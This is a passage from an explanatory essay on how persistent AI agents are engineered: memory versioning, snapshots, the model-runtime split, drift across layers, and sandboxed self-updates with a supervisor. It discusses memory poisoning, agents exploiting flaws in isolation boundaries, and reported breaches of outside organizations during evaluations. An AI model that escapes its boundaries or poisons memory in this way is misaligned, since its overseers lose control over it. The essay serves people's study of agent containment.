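Anthropic's system stores an agent's memories as small text files. According to Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, every change creates a permanent version, so an operator can see which session wrote an entry and restore an earlier version. Letta's *Context Repositories* does the same with git, the tool programmers use to track changes to code. *Git Context Controller* (2025) gives the agent itself commands to save a milestone, try an alternative plan on a separate branch and merge the results.

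A full log would also have helped in Chu's rename case, where a summary recorded an approval that had been withdrawn. Anthropic's runtime lets a model reread any part of the log, including the events just before an action, so the next instance could have found the withdrawal. But an instance that trusts its summary has no reason to check the log. A runtime that automatically checked the log before any action requiring approval would not rely on the instance to suspect a mistake.

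Version history has a similar weakness, because it helps only after someone notices a bad entry. Agents can write to their memory by default, and Anthropic warns that if an attacker gets malicious text into it, later sessions will read that text as trusted memory. Operators can make a memory store read-only, but then the agent stops learning from its work, which companies have a reason to avoid. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* reports that the retailer Rakuten credits memory with a 97% cut in first-pass errors, but doesn't explain how Rakuten measured this.

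### What a snapshot leaves behind

A snapshot is a saved copy of an agent's state. Restoring it rewinds the agent but not the outside world, as *Safe to Resume?* (2026) points out. Suppose an operator takes a snapshot at 10:00, the agent pays an invoice at 10:05, and its machine fails at 10:10. The restored agent has no memory of the payment, so it may pay the invoice again.

*ACRFence* (2026) identifies this as a case of the output commit problem, a long-standing problem in computing. Language models make it harder because a restored agent tends to word its request differently the next time, so a service that looks for exact duplicates may not recognize the repeat. The agent lacks a fact about its own past because the repair removed it, not because it has a false theory of itself.

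*AgentRewind* (2026) offers a partial remedy by restoring the agent's context and workspace together while keeping a memory of earlier attempts. Developers also have to know what each snapshot covers. OpenAI warns that its workspace snapshots skip remote storage, so restoring one does not revert the files there.

Copying an agent creates a different confusion, about which workspace belongs to which agent. Temporal, which sells software for long-running processes, offers a command that copies a running agent's workspace and starts another agent with the same conversation history. Both agents then have a record of accepting the job, and nothing in that history shows which is the original. Each needs to be told which workspace is its own, which the runtime could do in one line.

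### The Cartesian cut

*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) treats the boundary between model and runtime as a choice about where to place control. The paper divides an agent into a learned core (the model), an engineered runtime and a narrow symbolic interface between them. The model can act only by producing text that the runtime can parse, such as a tool call. It receives information about its permissions, stored memories or remaining attempts only when the runtime writes that information into the prompt.

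The paper calls this design "Cartesian agency" and systems built this way "Cartesian agents". Here "Cartesian" describes how the software is divided rather than the agent's beliefs, so it means something different from AIXI's dualism. A model in such a system may correctly represent itself as running on a server. *Split agent* is a less confusing name.

In brains, the parts that predict, remember and move muscles exchange signals constantly, because brains evolved to control bodies and prediction developed to serve control. Developers, by contrast, first train a language model to predict text and add the means of acting later. This works as well as it does because human text records the results of people's actions, along with their methods and the mistakes they corrected. However, a model trained mostly on accounts of other people's actions may be poor at judging what it can achieve with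 a particular tool.

Developers can strengthen the separation between an agent and its machinery, keep it as it is, or remove it. *Bounded services* strengthen it. The model plans, forecasts or checks, and people decide what to do with the result, so the model has few ways to damage its own machinery. People can use much of the model's intelligence without letting it act on its own for long periods. But they may follow bad advice or stop checking it, and a persuasive model can influence events without any tools.

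Split agents, the usual design today, act through tools. Developers can build them quickly on an existing model, replace one part at a time, and log or block actions at the interface. But errors compound over long tasks, and everything must pass through text, which creates a bottleneck. Split agents also show *wrapper sensitivity*, meaning that a small change to a prompt template, a tool description or the format of stored memories can alter their behavior even when the task is the same.

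*Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) reports that when researchers wrote agent specifications that several runtimes could execute, the results still depended on the runtime. An agent's beliefs about its own abilities may therefore hold for only one combination of model and runtime. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* raises the safety concern that a poorly fitted runtime can hide what a model can do, so a minor fix may suddenly unlock abilities that earlier tests missed.

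*Integrated agents* learn from feedback on their actions how to manage their own memory, decide when to stop, and recover from errors. According to the paper, they should cope better with disturbances and depend less on the details of a runtime. But they are harder to train, and gathering varied experience for them is expensive. They are also harder to audit, because outsiders can inspect or block fewer of their decisions. An integrated agent might learn more about its own machinery, but its engineers would have fewer ways to protect it from its mistakes.

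The paper offers a framework and no experiments, and leaves open which design will work best.

### Which parts of an agent change

How well any of these protections work depends on which part of the agent has changed. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, divides a persistent agent into five layers. Each layer gets a score from 0 to 1 for how fast it changes ($\mu$), how easily people can observe it (*o*), how easily they can reverse a change (*r*) and how strongly it affects later behavior (*c*). The difficulty of governing a layer is then

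$$g=\frac{\mu\,c\,(1-r)}{o+0.05}$$

| Layer | Speed of change | Influence | Reversibility | Visibility | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight changes after release | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| Memory | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Alignment training | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Pretraining | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Self-description | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.02 |

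Tallam chose these values to illustrate the idea and did not measure them. An agent may rewrite its self-description (a file about its character and role) every day, but anyone can read the file and restore it. People can also read an agent's memories, but cannot easily tell how much an entry will affect a later decision.

The layers also affect one another. An agent whose self-description calls for decisiveness may store different memories than a cautious agent would, and those memories remain after someone restores the original self-description. Tallam calls this the *ratchet problem*.

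To test it, Tallam gave GPT-4.1-mini a self-description that called for careful answers and acknowledged uncertainty, then replaced it with one that called for brief, decisive answers. While the edited version was in place, the agent met users who rewarded speed and confidence, and decided which interactions to store. Tallam then restored the careful description but kept the memories. GPT-4.1 judged how strongly the agent's answers to five ambiguous tasks, such as handling a suspicious payment, showed the decisive style. The average score was 2.0 under the original description, 7.0 after the edit and the added memories, and 5.4 after the restoration. The share of the change that remained was

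$$\frac{5.4-2.0}{7.0-2.0}=0.68$$

The agent may simply have been following its users' recorded preferences. To find out whether the edited description mattered, Tallam would need to compare this agent with one that gathered the same memories under the careful description.

A pilot study with GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced the judge with a numerical measure of how far an answer's meaning had moved from the original. The study used ten tasks and a fixed memory of 50 unrelated technical questions and answers. After the restoration, 78% of the shift remained on average for GPT-4o-mini and 80% for Haiku.

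Tallam warns that leftover memory may not be why the restored agent's answers differ from the original's, because almost any change to a prompt can change the answer. For GPT-4o-mini, the restored agent's answers were about as far from the original (0.149) as the answers of an agent with the edited description but no added memory (0.153). The measure also compares each original answer with itself, which sets the original condition's drift at zero and leaves out the usual variation between two answers to the same prompt.

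Tallam observes that developers usually reach a model through a service that keeps no state between calls, which supports the engineers. If the model's weights are fixed, restoring the old description and clearing the memory gives it exactly the input it had at the start. An operator who keeps every version can therefore undo any drift stored in text.

### An agent that maintains its own service

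Suppose a company's support agent also maintains the service it runs on. It installs updates, frees disk space, replaces expiring keys and restarts failed components. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) describes a runtime core that schedules an agent's tasks and can log its actions and guard its credentials and parts of its memory. Engineers would normally keep an agent away from this machinery, but maintaining it is part of this agent's job.

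*Code as Agent Harness* (2026) divides permissions into three levels. Read-only access lets an agent inspect files and logs. The next level lets it edit and test code in an isolated workspace, and full access covers credentials, deployment and destructive file operations. Our support agent can find a fault and write a repair with the two lower levels, but it needs full access to install it. Existing sandboxes suit this job poorly because, as *AgentKernel* (2026) notes, they mostly distinguish only between inside and outside the sandbox. *AgentKernel* instead sets permissions for each tool call, based partly on where the agent's information came from.

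Engineers can keep the agent separate from its machinery in several ways and still let it do its job. The weights can stay on the model provider's servers. The agent can read the log and the backups without having permission to erase them. A separate vault can issue a new key on request and use it on the agent's behalf, so the agent never has to handle the key.

The separation between the agent and its runtime survives only in part. The agent must be able to change the runtime, but it doesn't have to change the copy that is currently running it:

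1. The agent builds and tests an update in a sandbox.
2. It writes a handover note and asks a small supervisor program to install the update.
3. The supervisor starts the new version beside the old one and runs a series of checks.
4. If the new version passes, the supervisor switches to it and keeps the old one in reserve.

With a supervisor checking updates, one that breaks the runtime usually causes only one failed installation. If the agent installs 200 updates a year and each has a 2% chance of leaving it unable to run, the chance of at least one such failure in a year is about 98% without a supervisor. If the supervisor's checks catch 95% of bad updates, that chance falls to about 18%.

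The remaining failures are those nobody thought to check for. An updated agent might answer every test message correctly even though the update broke the scheduler that wakes it each night. Another update might convert the agent's memory to a new format, which the old version may be unable to read if the supervisor goes back to that version. Restoring a copy of the memory from before the conversion would fix this, but the copy would lack any notes the agent had written since.

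To be useful, the agent also needs some authority over its successors. Its updates can change what later instances remember, which tools they have and when they run. If it removes a scheduled job that looks unused but saves the agent's notes, the supervisor may install that mistake with the rest of the update. Permissions can also outlast the repairs that required them, because persistent agents tend to accumulate credentials over time (*Defensible Design for OpenClaw*, 2026).

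Someone must also maintain the supervisor. If the agent does, it can break the program that is supposed to restart it. If a person does it instead, the company keeps a way to restart the agent from outside, but the service no longer maintains itself entirely.

### Does engineering remove the problem or move it?

On the optimistic reading, these measures make naturalized induction unnecessary for most agents, because an agent that cannot stop the process running it doesn't need to know which process that is. On the other reading, the problem remains, but solving it now depends on engineers being right about what the agent can reach, rather than on the agent's model of itself. If the agent can reach the log they meant to keep from it, the protection fails.

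Anthropic's account supports both. After the split, a failed sandbox no longer ended a session. But the company also found that several assumptions in its earlier designs no longer held. Engineers had built the runtime on the assumption that everything the agent worked on was in the same container, which caused trouble when customers wanted to connect their own networks. They had also added resets that cleared the context, to stop Claude Sonnet 4.5 from wrapping up early as it neared its context limit. Claude Opus 4.5 did not wrap up early, so the resets became useless. Anthropic also decided against relying on access tokens with narrow permissions, because that would mean assuming it knew what Claude could not do with them.

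Moving the problem can still make it much smaller. Engineers can inspect a boundary in a way that they cannot inspect a belief spread across a model's weights. They can also test the boundary by trying to cross it, and repair it once for every agent that uses the system.

How much isolation helps depends on why an agent reaches the boundary. Even a boundary with a few obscure flaws will usually stop an agent that shuts down processes by accident, because the agent isn't looking for a way through. An agent trying to reach something on the other side may find those flaws, as the breaches of outside organizations during 2026 evaluations suggest. Isolation therefore protects better against self-model errors than against agents that understand their surroundings and have a reason to get out.

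### Are developers keeping the separation?

Engineers seem to be strengthening the separation between agents and their machinery in terms of where software runs. OpenAI's *The next evolution of the Agents SDK* (April 2026) announced tools that keep the runtime apart from the sandbox and restore an agent's state in a new container if the old one fails. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026) found that several widely used runtimes, including LangGraph and Microsoft's Agent Framework, can pause an agent and resume it later. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026) describes services in which agents coordinate the work, but conventional software still checks it and updates the records.

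Decisions are moving from the runtime into the model. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* argues that as developers train models on the outcomes of tool use, the models learn when to stop, what to save and how to recover from errors, which engineers once specified in the runtime. The paper predicts that this shift will continue unless developers deliberately resist it. Some product designs fit this prediction. OpenAI advertises a "model-native" runtime, fitted to the way its models work best, and Letta lets agents reorganize their own memory with the full set of command-line tools.

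A company can therefore put the runtime on a separate machine while letting the model control more of the agent's behavior. The separate machine still protects the runtime from a careless command, but protects less against a bad decision about what to remember, because the runtime will store that decision just as it would a good one.

These sources are better evidence of what developers offer than of what their customers run. OpenClaw, for example, stores an agent's instructions and memory on the computer the agent operates.
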